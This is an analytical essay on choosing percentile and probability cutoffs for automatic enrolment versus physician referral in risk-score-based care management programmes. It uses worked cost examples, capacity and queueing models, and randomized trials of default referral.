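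| Percentile of score | Probability of benefit | Cutoff that falls here |
|---|---|---|
| 55th | 0.13 | Lower, good reviewer |
| 80th | 0.24 | Lower, weak reviewer |
| 82nd | 0.25 | Single cutoff, no review |
| 83rd | 0.26 | Upper, weak reviewer |
| 97th | 0.50 | Upper, good reviewer |

On this curve, replacing the good reviewer with the weak one shrinks the referral tier from 42% of patients to 3% and expands the automatic tier from 3% to 17%. The hospital's real cutoffs would suit these values of B, H and r only if about one in eight patients at the 55th percentile and half of those at the 97th stood to benefit. The 2019 study did not estimate benefit, so we cannot tell from it whether the cutoffs meet this condition.

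A percentile cutoff is right only for the population that produced the curve. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, applies the same two-threshold method. It calculates the thresholds from the cost and accuracy of the test, then compares them with the probability that a fever is malaria in each age group and season. The test may therefore be worth doing in one season but not in another. A rule that tested a fixed percentage of patients would not adjust for the season, just as a percentile cutoff for care management does not adjust when the programme becomes more or less effective.

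### When the predicted probability is wrong

Everything so far assumes that p is correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and that with flawed estimates a separate threshold for each category can do better than one threshold for all. They tested this on remote-sensing images of English farmland, where a program had to tell five kinds of field apart. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate reported, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same images they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds.

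For care management, this suggests checking the two cutoffs separately. If the model overestimates benefit near the top of the ranking but is accurate in the middle, only the upper cutoff has to move. Moving a cutoff works when the model is wrong by the same amount for everyone with the same score, but no cutoff can separate patients who have the same score and very different chances of benefiting, as happens with label-choice bias.

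With the good reviewer, a patient whose true probability is 0.6 should be in the automatic tier. If the model puts this patient in the referral tier, the average loss is $130, because the physician will probably refer them anyway. If the model puts the patient below the lower cutoff, the loss is the full $1,400. Review also limits the loss from scores that are too high. Automatically enrolling a patient whose true probability is 0.1 loses $600, while sending the patient to a physician loses $80.

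A model can score many patients far too low. Luo and colleagues cite a study of a Medicaid programme in which the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk included only about half of the 1% who turned out to cost the most. High cost is not the same as high benefit, but the result shows that even a fairly generous referral tier can exclude many patients of interest, whom even perfect reviewers would then miss. A health system that distrusts its scores has good reason to set the lower cutoff below the calculated value, if its reviewers are accurate enough to make the extra reviews worthwhile.

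### When review accuracy changes with the score

The formulas also use the same s and f for every patient. A sensible physician would vary the standard of evidence with the patient's score, and might want strong evidence before referring a patient with a low score or turning down one with a high score. Mungan makes this point in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* about medical tests that give a range of results. The best threshold for calling a result positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so physicians test too few people.

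Adjusting the review standard to the patient's score can widen the referral tier substantially. Suppose the good reviewer can also apply a strict standard (s = 0.5, f = 0.05) or a lenient one (s = 0.95, f = 0.6). The strict standard makes review worthwhile at scores down to 0.06, and the lenient one makes it worthwhile at scores up to 0.64. The referral tier then runs from 0.06 to 0.64 instead of from 0.13 to 0.50. Physicians can make this adjustment only if they have some idea of the patient's score.

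Physicians may also adjust in the wrong direction. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used a model of heart attack risk and found that physicians tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test many who were predictably at high risk. Referrals to a care manager may follow a different pattern from emergency diagnosis, but if they follow the same one, f would be too high near the lower cutoff and s too low near the upper one. Raising f to 0.5 at the bottom moves the lower cutoff from 0.13 to 0.19, and reducing s to 0.6 at the top moves the upper cutoff from 0.50 to 0.34. The tier between them should then be less than half as wide.

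### When physicians repeat the model's mistakes

The last assumption is that the physician is no more likely to overlook a patient who would benefit if the model has underrated that patient, and no more likely to misjudge a patient who would not benefit if the model has overrated that patient. Böttcher and Felder make the equivalent assumption when they combine medical tests. They note that this assumption is common because it simplifies the mathematics, but that real test results may be correlated.

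In an extreme case, a physician simply follows the score. Suppose there are 100 patients with a probability of benefit of 0.1 and 100 with a probability of 0.6, and the physician refers 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, chosen at random within each group. Across all 200 patients, this physician refers 79% of those who would benefit and 35% of those who would not, which looks almost as accurate as the good reviewer. But among patients with the same score, the physician refers those who would benefit and those who would not at the same rate, so the health system has paid $50 a patient for a review that adds no information to the score.

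Real physicians will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Their judgement adds most when it draws on information missing from the claims. A patient who rarely gets care has few diagnoses in the claims and may also be unfamiliar to the physician, so the model and the physician may both underestimate the patient's needs. The same could happen to Black patients if, as the 2019 study suggested, the way physicians treat them is one reason less is spent on their care. A health system using these formulas therefore has to measure s and f among patients with similar scores, and separately for the groups whose needs the model is most likely to underestimate.

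## Fitting the cutoffs to programme places and reviewers' time

The formulas above assume that a health system can pay for every review and enrolment that is worth its cost. In practice, it has a limited number of care managers, and its physicians have limited time for reviews. Percentile cutoffs are convenient under these limits because the health system knows how many patients each tier will contain before it calculates any scores.

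### What a percentile cutoff fixes and what it leaves open

A percentile cutoff fixes the size of a tier, but the probability of benefit at the cutoff can change over time. A fixed-probability cutoff, such as the 13% risk threshold in the Wisconsin programme, applies the same standard to every patient, so the number who qualify varies.

Suppose that 3% of 100,000 patients have a probability of benefit above 0.50, so a cutoff at the 97th percentile and a fixed cutoff at 0.50 select the same 3,000 people. The health system then takes over practices with 20,000 sicker patients, 9% of whom are above 0.50. The fixed cutoff now selects 4,800 patients and the percentile cutoff only 3,600. Under the percentile cutoff, the other 1,200 fall into the referral tier, although patients with the same probabilities would have been in the automatic tier the year before.

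If patients put off appointments, for example during an epidemic, they will have fewer claims, and a model based on claims will predict lower costs for them. A fixed cutoff on predicted cost would then select fewer people even though nobody is healthier. A percentile cutoff would still fill the programme, but people with less need may move up the ranking if some groups put off more care than others.

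Filling the programme is useful only if the people at the top of the ranking need it. Quinton, Duru and colleagues (2021), in *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid*, studied a telephone-based programme that the insurer UnitedHealthcare ran for Medicaid members in 15 states. Members were eligible if their spending in the previous year was in the top 5% and the company's risk score predicted it would stay there. Between 2012 and 2015, 676,161 adults qualified. The researchers took the 484,328 who had a full year of records and grouped them by diagnosis. About a fifth had relatively few conditions and averaged 0.3 hospital admissions a year, while a group with complex illness averaged 2.0. Another group, 13% of the total, was mostly women with complications of pregnancy, whose costs would often have fallen without any programme.

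Quinton and colleagues suggest that the healthier group may include people whose spending was already returning to normal, which is common after an unusually expensive year. The same team had earlier found that the programme did not reduce hospital stays or emergency visits for most members. A care manager therefore could not necessarily do much for someone in the top 5%.

A health system also has to choose whether to rank patients within each practice or all together. If it ranks them within each practice, a practice full of healthy young adults gets as many automatic places per patient as one full of frail older people. Ranking everyone together gives more places to the practice with frail older patients, but also gives its physicians more reviews to do.

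A health system can combine the two kinds of cutoff by choosing the percentile that fits its number of places, then checking the probability of benefit at that percentile each time it ranks its patients. If the probability is below the break-even value (0.25 in the earlier example), the health system should leave some places empty or offer them to another population.

### Where a limited number of reviews does most good

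*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) works out whom to review when both reviews and places are limited. The paper is about aid programmes, but the problem has the same form. Let a be the share of patients whom physicians can review, b the share for whom the programme has places, and p a patient's probability of benefit. A review shows for certain whether the patient would benefit, and the goal is to give as many places as possible to patients who would.

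They prove that the best plan has two cutoffs. The programme directly enrols everyone above the upper one, reviews everyone in the band just below it, and enrols the reviewed patients who would benefit. If F(x) is the share of patients with p below x, and m is the average p in the band, the cutoffs have to satisfy two budget equations:

F(upper) − F(lower) = a

1 − F(upper) + am = b

The first equation sets the number of reviews equal to the number available, and the second does the same for places. Every directly enrolled patient takes a place, but a reviewed patient takes one only if they would benefit, so the reviewed patients together take *am* places.

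A programme should enrol the highest-scoring patients directly. Suppose it instead reviews a patient with a score of 0.9 and directly enrols one with a score of 0.6. On average they take 1.9 places, 0.9 for the first patient and 1 for the second. If the programme enrols the first directly and reviews the second, it still expects to help 1.5 people, but they take only 1.6 places on average, which leaves 0.3 of a place for someone else. Reviews far down the ranking are also wasted, because reviewers rarely find anyone to enrol there.

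The band always straddles the point where a single cutoff would lie. Without reviews, the programme would enrol the top b of patients. With reviews, it directly enrols the top b − am, and the remaining am fall in the band. A fraction m of the reviewed patients would have received a place on their score alone. Half of the reviews go to people above the single cutoff if the average probability in the band is 0.5, and a fifth do if it is 0.2.

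When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equations have an exact solution:

upper = (1 − b − a²/2) / (1 − a)

lower = upper − a

With reviews for 5% of patients and places for 10%, the cutoffs are 0.946 and 0.896. In a population of 10,000, the programme directly enrols 539 people and reviews 500, of whom it enrols 461 and turns away 39. The share of places that go to people who would benefit rises from 95.0% to 98.5%, or from 950 people to 985. That is one more person for about every 14 reviews. The gain per review falls from 0.09 of a person for the first few reviews to 0.05 for the last few.

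Reviews add little here because the score is already so good at the top of the ranking. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues simulated populations that differed in how informative the score was, with places for 35% of people and enough reviews for another 35%.

| Probability of benefit in the population | Correct places without review | Correct places with review |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 82% | 98% |
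| Clustered around 0.5 | 61% | 83% |
| Exactly 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 75% |

In a fourth population, almost everyone was close to 0 or 1, and the score alone placed everyone correctly. Care management probably resembles the middle row more than this population, because even good models leave most of the variation in patients' later spending unexplained.

### Splitting one budget between reviews and places

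If the same budget pays for reviews and places, the health system also has to decide how much to spend on each. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues show that the upper cutoff then depends only on the two prices:

upper cutoff = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a place)

Enrolling someone without a review wastes a place with probability 1 − p. A review avoids that waste, so it is worth paying for when the expected waste exceeds the price of the review. If a review costs $50 and a place costs $1,000, the upper cutoff is 0.95, the same as the one calculated earlier for a perfect reviewer. The budget determines only the lower cutoff.

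The rule applies only if the budget can cover a place for everyone above the upper cutoff. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with evenly spread probabilities, enrolling the 500 above 0.95 costs $500,000. With less than that, the health system should spend the whole budget on places and review nobody. With $700,000, it can also review about 200 patients just below 0.95 and enrol those who would benefit.

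Managers can use the same result when deciding whom to hire. One more review does (1 − upper) times as much good as one more place. With the upper cutoff at 0.95, 20 more reviews do as much good as one more place. At 0.50 it takes only two, so buying more physician time may be the cheaper way to improve the programme.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried the method on data from two other fields. One test used US census records and a $50,000 income line, with places for 30% of people. The other used plots of land in a Colombian municipality, where about 10% were contaminated with explosives and there were enough clearance teams for 10% of the plots. When there were as many reviews as places, the share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 80% in the income test and from 39% to 70% in the demining test. Reviewing people or plots at random added only 4 or 5 percentage points, although that comparison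 relied on a weaker model. Both tests were simulations, and each "review" revealed an answer the researchers already had.

The theorem assumes that reviews are perfect. This is reasonable for income or landmines, because an official can read a payslip and a team can search a field, but a physician cannot look up whether a care manager would help a patient. The theorem also assumes that the status a review reveals exists before anyone allocates a place, whereas the benefit of care management arises only in response to the programme. Finally, it assumes that the probabilities are correct, although estimated probabilities still gave large gains in the two tests. For care management, the theorem is best read as a guide to where reviews should go, with its gains as an upper limit.

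### The workload of the 55th to 97th percentile tier

The theorem also assumes fewer reviews than places, and the documented design has far more. It flags 42% of patients for physician review, and 1.3% of patients enrolled, which is 32 reviews for every enrolment. If physicians could review that many people without error and without taking time from other work, an automatic tier would be pointless. The health system would start reviewing at the top of the ranking and stop when the programme was full. If half of the top-ranked patients would benefit, it would fill the programme after reviewing 2.6% of its population.

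A physician with 2,000 patients whose scores are typical of the health system would have 60 in the automatic tier and 840 in the referral tier. At an assumed three minutes each, reviewing the 840 takes 42 hours. Around 26 of the 2,000 patients enrol, so even if all of them came from the referral tier, the physician would spend 1.6 hours reviewing for each patient enrolled. Three minutes is probably too little for a physician who opens the record, and at ten minutes the total is 140 hours. If the list refreshes every month, each later review should take less time because most of the names will be the same as the month before.

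A health system can start instead from the time its physicians have:

share reviewed = (60 × hours available) / (minutes per review × number of patients)

With five hours a year and three minutes per review, the physician can review 100 patients, or 5% of the 2,000. If the upper cutoff stays at the 97th percentile, the lower one has to be at the 92nd.

The number of referrals also has to fit the number of places. Suppose a fifth of the 840 patients would benefit, and the physician is the good reviewer from the earlier example, who refers 80% of those who would benefit and 30% of those who would not. This physician refers 336 patients, which together with the automatic tier makes 396 candidates for 26 places.

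Cutoffs that ignore limits on places and reviewing time lead to too many enrolments or reviews. The health system can include these limits in the earlier formulas by adding a charge for whatever is scarce. When places are scarce, it subtracts a charge from B, the gain from enrolling someone who benefits, and adds the same amount to H, the loss from enrolling someone who does not. When reviewing time is scarce, it adds a charge to r, the cost of a review. It then increases each charge until the expected enrolments fit the places and the expected reviews fit the hours. The table shows the good reviewer's cutoffs with invented charges.

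| What is scarce | Charge | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Places | $1,500 more per place | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Reviewing time | $150 more per review | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Both | Both charges | 0.49 | 0.76 |

A shortage of places raises both cutoffs, whereas a shortage of reviewing time brings them closer together, so that physicians review only the patients for whom their opinion matters most. Some of the patients they no longer review are enrolled automatically, and the others are not enrolled. If a health system short of reviewing time raises only the lower cutoff, its physicians still review patients just below the upper cutoff whom it would do better to enrol automatically.

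### When few of the listed patients enrol

Physicians ignore some names on a list, and patients turn down some offers. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, calculate how long the list should be when this happens. In their model, the health system lists everyone above a cutoff. Each listed patient, or their physician, requests a place with a certain probability. Unlisted patients also make requests, but less often. If there are more requests than places, the programme chooses among them at random.

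To fill the places exactly, the health system should list this share of patients:

share listed = (places per patient − request rate without listing) / increase in the rate from listing

Chan and colleagues illustrate the model with 100 people whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An unlisted person makes a request with probability 0.1 and a listed person with probability 0.6. If each score is a probability of benefit, their figures imply the following numbers of people helped.

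| Places | List that just fills the places | People helped | Best list | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | 5.0 | Top 30% | 7.1 |
| 20 | Top 20% | 14.0 | Top 30% | 14.2 |
| 40 | Top 60% | 26.0 | Top 60% | 26.0 |

With ten places, unprompted requests alone would fill the programme, but they come from people with average scores. Listing the top 30% produces more requests than the programme can accept, and most come from people with high scores, who get most of the places. Listing more than 30% brings in too many people with lower scores. The best cutoff therefore either fills the places or gives the highest average benefit per place, whichever lists more people. If nobody makes unprompted requests, the health system only needs a cutoff that fills its places.

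This could explain a very wide referral tier. If physicians refer about 3% of the patients listed for them, a health system with places for 1.3% of its patients has to list more than 40% of them to fill those places. The 2019 data fit this explanation, but physicians may instead have referred many patients to a programme that was already full. A shorter list would leave places empty if physicians refer few patients, but would save physicians' time with little effect on enrolment if the programme is full. A health system can distinguish these explanations by counting referrals as well as enrolments.

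In the model, physicians' judgement adds no information beyond the score, because a listed patient is equally likely to request a place whether or not they would benefit. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assume the opposite, that a review is always right, and real physicians fall somewhere between the two. The model also assumes that places are filled by choosing at random among requests. If care managers instead work through referrals in order of score, a long list does much less harm, and in the extreme case the health system could list everyone. But every added name still takes up a physician's time, and the basic model does not count that time. When a health system can list only a limited number of people, Chan and colleagues stop the list at that limit.

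They also simulated a sepsis alert using records from eight New York hospitals. A physician assistant covered 200 patients per shift and could check between 10 and 100 of them. Cutoffs fixed at the 60th or 80th percentile found up to 40% fewer cases than the best cutoff for the same capacity. A clinician estimated the rates at which staff respond to alerts, so the 40% is illustrative.

The simulation also compared two models. One ranked patients slightly better overall, with an AUC (the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not) of 0.826 against 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the other model found up to 22.8% more cases, because it was more accurate at the top of the ranking. A health system choosing a risk model for a small programme should likewise compare accuracy near the cutoffs that its places and reviewers' time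 allow.

### When the backlog grows

The calculations so far set the cutoffs once, but places open up and fill again during the year. Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, study a queue in which admitting one patient lengthens the wait for those who come later. The best rule admits a patient if the expected benefit is above a cutoff that depends on the current queue length. For care management, this suggests accepting patients with smaller expected benefits when care managers have free places and requiring larger benefits when they are nearly full.

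Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that decides low-risk cases automatically and sends risky ones to human reviewers. A case should go to a reviewer if the expected cost of an automatic mistake exceeds the review fee plus the cost of delaying other cases. That delay grows with the backlog, so the cutoff for review should rise as the backlog does. If the model becomes less reliable, the cutoff should fall, as long as the extra mistakes cost more than the extra congestion.

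Their simulation of content moderation supports adjusting the cutoff to the backlog, but doesn't establish how much to adjust it. The adjustable cutoff reduced the simulated cost by 55% compared with a fixed one, and a version that responded to the backlog but ignored the model's reliability achieved nearly all of that reduction. But the fixed cutoff was a weak baseline. Its average queue was only 0.22 cases and its rate of severe errors was 41%, so it was sending too few cases to reviewers. They nevertheless attribute "massive queues" to it. They also give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, when five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle only six.

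Their capacity limit is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the simulation. A health system can list the cases it is unwilling to leave to the score alone and calculate how long they take to review. If that is more time than the reviewers have, no choice of cutoffs will fix the shortage, and the health system has to find more reviewers or accept more unreviewed cases. The limit optimistically assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate however long the queue gets.

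Reviewers may also raise the cutoff on their own. In a general model of people checking AI output, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that a reviewer glances at each case, estimates the risk of an error and decides whether to look further. The reviewer checks a case only if the risk is above

cost of the reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

Here the burden of a review includes the delay it causes to other cases, which increases steeply as the reviewer gets busier. Average waiting time is proportional to load/(1 − load), where load is the share of available time in use. This ratio is 4 when the load is 80% and 19 when it is 95%, so a health system shouldn't plan to use every available hour.

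In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky cases become more common and the minimum risk at which a reviewer checks a case rises from 11% to 33%. By their formula, the reviewer then spends almost three quarters less time on a case with a 50% risk. A case with a 20% risk, which the reviewer would have checked before, now goes unchecked, although errors have become more common. These are theoretical results for a reviewer who rationally weighs delay against mistakes, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test them on real reviewers.

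A physician with a long referral list is in a similar position. Reviewing all 840 patients at three minutes each takes 42 hours, so a physician with ten hours can review about 200. If the physician starts with the highest scores, the lower cutoff is in practice the 87th percentile, although the health system still records it as the 55th. If the list is alphabetical, the score may have little to do with which patients are reviewed.

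## What automatic enrolment achieves compared with referral

Patients in the automatic tier don't have to wait for a physician's review, but they still have to pass an eligibility check, answer a letter or phone call, agree to take part and speak to a care manager. In several large programmes, most of them dropped out before completing these steps.

### From flag to first contact

*Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full counts from an insurer's programme for adults whose spending was in the top 5% and who a model predicted would stay there. The insurer randomized 157,102 of these patients to an offer of help or to usual care, but 63,723 of them (41%) turned out to be ineligible. Some had left the health plan, some were 65 or older, and some qualified for another programme, such as one for cancer or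 kidney failure. The researchers also removed people who had joined before randomization, so an ordinary programme would lose somewhat fewer.

The insurer then sent each eligible patient in the offer group a letter or email, followed by up to four phone calls, usually from a nurse. Only 26% took part. If the same rates applied to everyone the model flagged, about 15 in every 100 would join the programme.

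Those figures don't separate patients who refused from patients whom nobody reached. *Higher and Lower Intensity Outreach to Increase Enrollment* (Matathia, Alani and colleagues, 2026) reports the two groups separately for a programme that gave food to Medicaid patients in Massachusetts. A computer report listed patients who seemed to qualify. Staff checked 370 records, spending under five minutes on each, and excluded 115. Coordinators later wrote to 85 eligible patients and phoned them up to three times. They spoke to 68, of whom 66 enrolled, one declined and one was ineligible. Nearly all the loss came from the 17 patients they didn't reach, although free food is easier to accept than a care manager.

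Some programmes enrol patients before anyone has spoken to them, so the enrolment rate is a poor measure of how many take part. *Health Care Use and Costs for Participants* describes a diabetes programme run by TRICARE, the US military's health insurance, in 2007 and 2008. The programme selected 37,370 patients automatically and enrolled everyone who did not opt out. 11% opted out, and three quarters of the rest received newsletters but never took up the phone counselling. About 22% of the selected patients therefore had regular contact with a care manager.

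Contra Costa County in California also enrolled Medicaid patients by risk score alone. Fleming, Safaeinili and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the effective mechanisms of a social needs case management program*, report that about 40% went on to use the service, averaging 17 contacts each. Case managers said many patients distrusted them at first because professionals had let them down before. A health system comparing routes into a programme should count first conversations with a care manager rather than enrolments.

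### Taking the physician's decision out of the path

*Trends in cardiac rehabilitation enrollment post-coronary artery bypass grafting* (Miralles-Resurreccion, Grace and Cuenza, 2022) covers 4,792 patients whom staff at a heart hospital in the Philippines referred to rehabilitation after bypass surgery. A checklist triggered 1,892 of these referrals on the third day after the operation, and physicians made the other 2,900 at their discretion. Of the automatically referred patients, 225 (11.9%) enrolled by attending at least one session, compared with 169 (5.8%) of the others.

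The checklist probably explains only part of the higher enrolment. It applied to patients on an insurance package that accepted only people aged 70 or under having a first, uncomplicated bypass. It also prompted a nurse to explain rehabilitation at the bedside and encourage the patient to attend. Enrolment in the automatic group peaked at 23.4% in the second year and then fell sharply, although the checklist remained in use. Everyone in the comparison already had a referral, so it doesn't test the main thing automation should do, which is to make sure nobody is forgotten. Another 2,396 bypass patients at the hospital were never referred.

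Randomized trials avoid most of these problems. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 US hospitals of automatic consultation orders for palliative care, which treats symptoms and helps seriously ill patients plan their care. The hospitals switched at staggered times from letting clinicians order a consultation to ordering one automatically unless the clinician cancelled it. Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, the share who received a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%. The National Institute on Aging, which funded the trial, reports that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders. Many patients with an active order therefore never had the consultation, perhaps because the hospitals were not required to add palliative care staff.

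*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to a health system's automatic tier, which randomized 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Each week an algorithm scored patients due for a visit, and a researcher checked the records of those above the cutoff. In seven clinics, the oncology clinician then received a message and could stop the referral within 48 hours, but was asked to give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit. Clinicians stopped the referral for 31 of the 296 patients in these clinics. Another 166 agreed to a visit, and 130 patients (43.9% of the 296) completed one within 12 weeks. In the clinics where clinicians had to start the referral themselves, 8.3% of patients completed a visit in that time.

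The food programme was also a randomized trial. Besides the 85 patients who received a letter and calls, 85 received only the letter. Another 85 received neither, but their clinicians could refer them.

| Service | Design | Step measured | Automatic or default route | Clinician's referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac rehabilitation | Cohort | Attended a session | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Palliative care in hospital | Randomized | Had a consultation | 43.9% | 16.6% |
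| Palliative care for cancer | Randomized | Completed a visit | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Food, letter and calls | Randomized | Enrolled | 78% | 6% |
| Food, letter only | Randomized | Enrolled | 39% | 6% |

In the randomized trials, the automatic route raised enrolment by 27 to 72 percentage points. Presenting participation as the default while still requiring consent adds much less. *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* (Mehta, Teel and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of inviting patients to monitor their blood pressure at home. One group had to opt in, while the other received the monitor in the post with a letter that treated taking part as the default. Both groups still had to answer the phone and consent. Enrolment was 33.9% in the opt-in group and 37.5% in the default group, a difference that could easily be chance.

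Results from outside patient care are similar in size. In *Effect of Opt-In vs Opt-Out Framing on Enrollment*, a trial of a Covid testing programme, opt-out wording raised enrolment from 22% to 27%. In *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, which concerns a step-tracking study, the share of people contacted who reached randomization rose from 1.0% to 3.6%. A default has a large effect when it spares a busy clinician from having to act, but little effect when the patient has to act anyway.

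### Silence as a yes

Clinicians in these trials' comparison groups had no list of flagged patients to consider, whereas physicians in the referral tier of a two-cutoff programme do. The trials therefore show that automatic offers beat unprompted referral, but an automatic tier's advantage over a well-run referral tier is probably smaller.

The cancer trial offers a clue about why clinicians refer so few people. When oncologists had to start the referral, about 92% of patients had no visit, but when they only had to object, they did so for 10.5% of patients. Most of the missing referrals therefore can't have been deliberate decisions against a visit. However, oncologists who didn't object did not necessarily agree, and some may not have read the message.

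A health system could use this in its referral tier by deciding in advance what happens when a physician doesn't reply. In the earlier example with the good reviewer, patients between 0.13 and 0.50 go to a physician, and enrolment without review breaks even at 0.25. If a missing reply carries no information about the patient, the system should by default enrol referred patients above 0.25 and not enrol those below it. The physician can still overrule either default. When places are scarce, the dividing point has to rise along with the cutoffs.

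### Whether patients do better

The insurer's trial found no benefit from the automatic offer. Over 12 months, patients in the offer group averaged 0.010 hospital admissions a month and those in usual care 0.009. Both groups averaged 0.033 emergency visits a month. Monthly costs were $2,568 in the offer group and $2,507 in usual care. Low uptake could have hidden an effect, so Duru and colleagues also estimated the effect on patients who took part because of the offer. They found no improvement there either, so better ways of enrolling people would not have made this programme effective.

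Contra Costa's results were better, although its enrolment was just as automatic. HealthDay (2022) reports that the trial covered 57,972 randomized enrolments of patients in the top 15% for risk. *Effect of social needs case management on hospital use* (Brown, Hernandez and Levin, 2022) found that the intervention group had 11% fewer hospital admissions and 28% fewer avoidable ones, even though only 40% engaged. The two programmes offered very different services. The insurer's nurses worked by phone, usually for about 60 days, while Contra Costa's case managers aimed to meet patients at least monthly for a year and could provide phones, transport and housing vouchers.

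The palliative care trials had mixed results. Default orders in hospital did not shorten stays, but more patients went on to hospice care. In the cancer trial, among patients who died, 6.5% of the default group had received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% of the other group. These were only 6 and 14 patients. Quality of life did not improve, but about half of the follow-up surveys were missing.

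### Endorsement or selection

In Michigan, physicians' practices did much better than a health plan at getting patients to take part. *Comparison of Provider and Plan-Based Targeting Strategies for Disease Management* (Annis, Holtrop and colleagues, 2015) covers 51 practices that received monthly lists of the plan's members, with risk scores. The practices approached 38% of 6,988 patients and engaged half of those they approached. The plan's nurses, who phoned members outside the pilot, engaged 13%. The plan's own criteria would have picked 16% of the practices' patients, and only 7% met both sets of criteria. Two unrelated selections of 38% and 16% would overlap by 6%, so the practices' choices were almost unrelated to the plan's criteria.

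The gap in uptake may arise because people trust an offer from their own physician, or because practices approach only people who are likely to say yes. Staff told the researchers that physicians picked patients they thought would benefit and be willing to take part, and one organisation valued the physician as a "participation screener".

Selection alone probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose 13% of all the practices' patients would have accepted a call from the plan. The practices approached 38% of their patients, so even if they had identified every willing patient, these would make up only 34% of those approached, whereas 50% engaged. The argument is weaker if the plan's high-risk members were harder to engage than the average patient, but willingness across the practices would have to reach 19% for selection to explain the whole gap.

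A comparison within one physician organisation also suggests that how the offer is made affects whether patients engage. Practices where the physician made the offer during a visit engaged 71% of patients, and practices that phoned engaged 20%. The practices were not randomised, so their patients may have differed. But the food programme's coordinators enrolled almost everyone they spoke to without any word from the physician. The Boston programme's early trouble with calls from an outside company suggests that patients mainly want to know who is calling.

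A health system can therefore try to keep the physician's endorsement without letting the physician decide who gets an offer. The physician can sign the letter or mention the programme at the next visit, but the automatic offer goes out even if the physician does neither. Randomizing patients in the automatic tier to a letter with or without the physician's signature would measure the effect of endorsement without bias from physicians choosing which patients to endorse.

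Uptake also affects whether an automatic tier is worth having. The earlier formulas assumed that everyone put forward enrols. Suppose instead that 26% accept an automatic offer and 50% accept after a physician's referral. For a patient with a 0.6 probability of benefit, direct enrolment is then worth $364 and review by the good reviewer $610, which reverses the earlier result. Ignoring the small cost of a review, the automatic tier pays only if

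uptake of automatic offers > s × uptake after referral

where s is the share of benefiting patients whom the physician refers. With the good reviewer, automatic offers need at least 80% of the uptake that referrals get. With a physician who refers only a tenth of the patients who would benefit, they need just 10%.

### The price of a wrong automatic enrolment

The largest direct cost is a wasted place. Fierce Healthcare, a trade news outlet, reports that Contra Costa spent more than $22 million and saved about $3.4 million on hospital care in the first year, or 17% of the programme's one-year cost. The 17% figure implies a one-year cost of about $20 million, or roughly $3,300 for each of the 6,000 patients the programme could serve at a time.

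How much of that a non-participant wastes depends on when the health system commits the place. In the earlier example, where a place costs $1,000, the break-even probability of 0.25 holds if the money is spent only once the patient takes part. If a care manager holds the place open regardless, and 40% of patients engage, the break-even probability becomes

0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63

Programmes can avoid this by assigning each care manager more patients than they have places for. Contra Costa may already have done so with its caseloads of about 90, since 40% engagement would leave a case manager with 36 active patients.

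An unwanted call costs far less. If letters and calls cost $30 per patient (an invented figure) and 26% take part, outreach adds about $115 per participant and raises the break-even probability only from 0.25 to 0.28. A call about groceries does the patient no harm, but an unexpected call about palliative care could frighten someone who doesn't know how ill they are. Parikh and colleagues list clinicians' worry about patients' reactions among the barriers to referral, and their nurses followed a script. Only four of the patients who declined gave a reason. Two said their symptoms were under control, and two felt they already had too many appointments.

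When the programme is full, enrolling a patient who won't benefit also takes a place from someone who might. Suppose the next patient in line has a 0.4 probability of benefit. Enrolling that patient would have been worth $600 on average, so giving the place to someone who gains nothing loses $1,600 instead of $1,000. The programme has no file on people it never contacted, so the displaced patient's loss goes unrecorded.

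### Why an offer is easier to automate than a refusal

There are several chances to correct a wrong offer. Staff check the record, and in the food programme they removed almost a third of the names at this stage. The care manager then speaks to the patient and may find that there is nothing to do. The patient can also say no. If nobody catches the mistake, the patient receives some help they didn't need.

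A wrong refusal gets none of these checks. Nobody opens the record of a patient below the lower cutoff, and the patient doesn't know there was anything to ask for. The health system also learns nothing from the mistake, since it can't tell how the patient would have fared in the programme. This is a good reason to use a score alone to make offers but hold it to a higher standard before using it to rule people out. In the documented design, the score alone determines both. A health system can soften the exclusions by letting physicians refer patients who are not on any list, as all the randomized trials of default referral did.

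The argument depends on the programme having room for everyone who accepts. When places are fixed, offering one to a patient means refusing someone else, who has none of the protections that make offers safe to automate. Consent doesn't prevent this, because people readily accept help that does them little good. Thousands of patients joined the insurer's programme, which had no measurable effect on their hospital use. If the score has label-choice bias, as in the 2019 study, automatic offers can take places from people with greater need.

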